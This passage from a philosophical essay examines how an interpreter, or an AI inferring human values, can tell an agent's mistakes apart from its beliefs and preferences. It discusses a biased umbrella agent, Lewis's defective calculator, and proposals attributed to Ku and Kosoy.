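All these proposals count against a third reading of the agent with the amplifier, on which the amplifier belongs to the planner. On this reading, the agent is initially 30 per cent confident of rain, values having the umbrella in the rain at 3, and gives rain twice the weight it should. After dark clouds appear, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 3.5 and taking it has 3.44, but the agent takes it. It is therefore making a small mistake, and a friend should tell it to leave the umbrella at home.

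If the amplifier is a fault, a charitable interpreter misreads the agent by explaining its mistake as a belief or a preference. The interpreter could misread Mr Smith in the same way if he is confident that the operation will succeed but too timid to bet on it. To rationalize his behavior, the interpreter would take him to be either less confident of success or less interested in the money than he is.

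Lewis's 1983 postscripts partly answer this by interpreting kinds of agent before individuals. He imagines a defective pocket calculator in a state that, in every other calculator of the same model, stores a certain number in register 17. If we looked only at the defective calculator, we would have no reason to read the state that way. Lewis argues that it still has that number in register 17, because the state gets its meaning from its usual role in calculators of that model. Similarly, if most umbrella agents have no amplifier, we can read registers A and B in the one with the amplifier as we would in a normal agent, and conclude that it plans badly.

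But this allows only for exceptions. If every umbrella agent had an amplifier, its effect would be part of the normal role, and the third reading would lose its support. Lewis says that such failures can't be too common. Many human biases are common, including the one that made people's bids for goods depend on their social security numbers. Lewis asks only that the best scheme conform more or less, so his account could probably accommodate a widespread bias that affected a small part of life. It would have more trouble with a species that was badly wrong about probabilities in general.

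Ku allows for irrationality by looking at what people would value if they decided better. A person's higher-order preferences concern what to value or how to decide. Ku's program simulates many possible futures for the person and gives more weight to those that satisfy these preferences without unrelated changes in values.

A reader asked how to recognise an unrelated change, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku answered that a change is a distortion if it comes from something other than satisfying the person's higher-order criteria, such as noise or mere association. That seems right for someone who wishes they worried less about rain. But we have to find the higher-order preferences in the brain too, using the same principles. If we have already misread a person's mistake as a taste with them, the person's apparent wish to keep the taste may come from the same misreading.

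Kosoy thinks the objection that people aren't rational is confused, because when we ask whether an AI would be good for us, we already assume that we have values and can choose according to them. She compares this with the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without difficulty even though it isn't perfectly well defined, since nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. This is a fair reason to treat people as having desires, but it doesn't tell us which of their actions are mistakes. Kosoy herself says that we can presumably infer an agent's utility function exactly only as the agent approaches perfect rationality, when nobody could improve on its choices. For a less rational agent, errors in our inference might cancel out whatever we gained by choosing better on its behalf.
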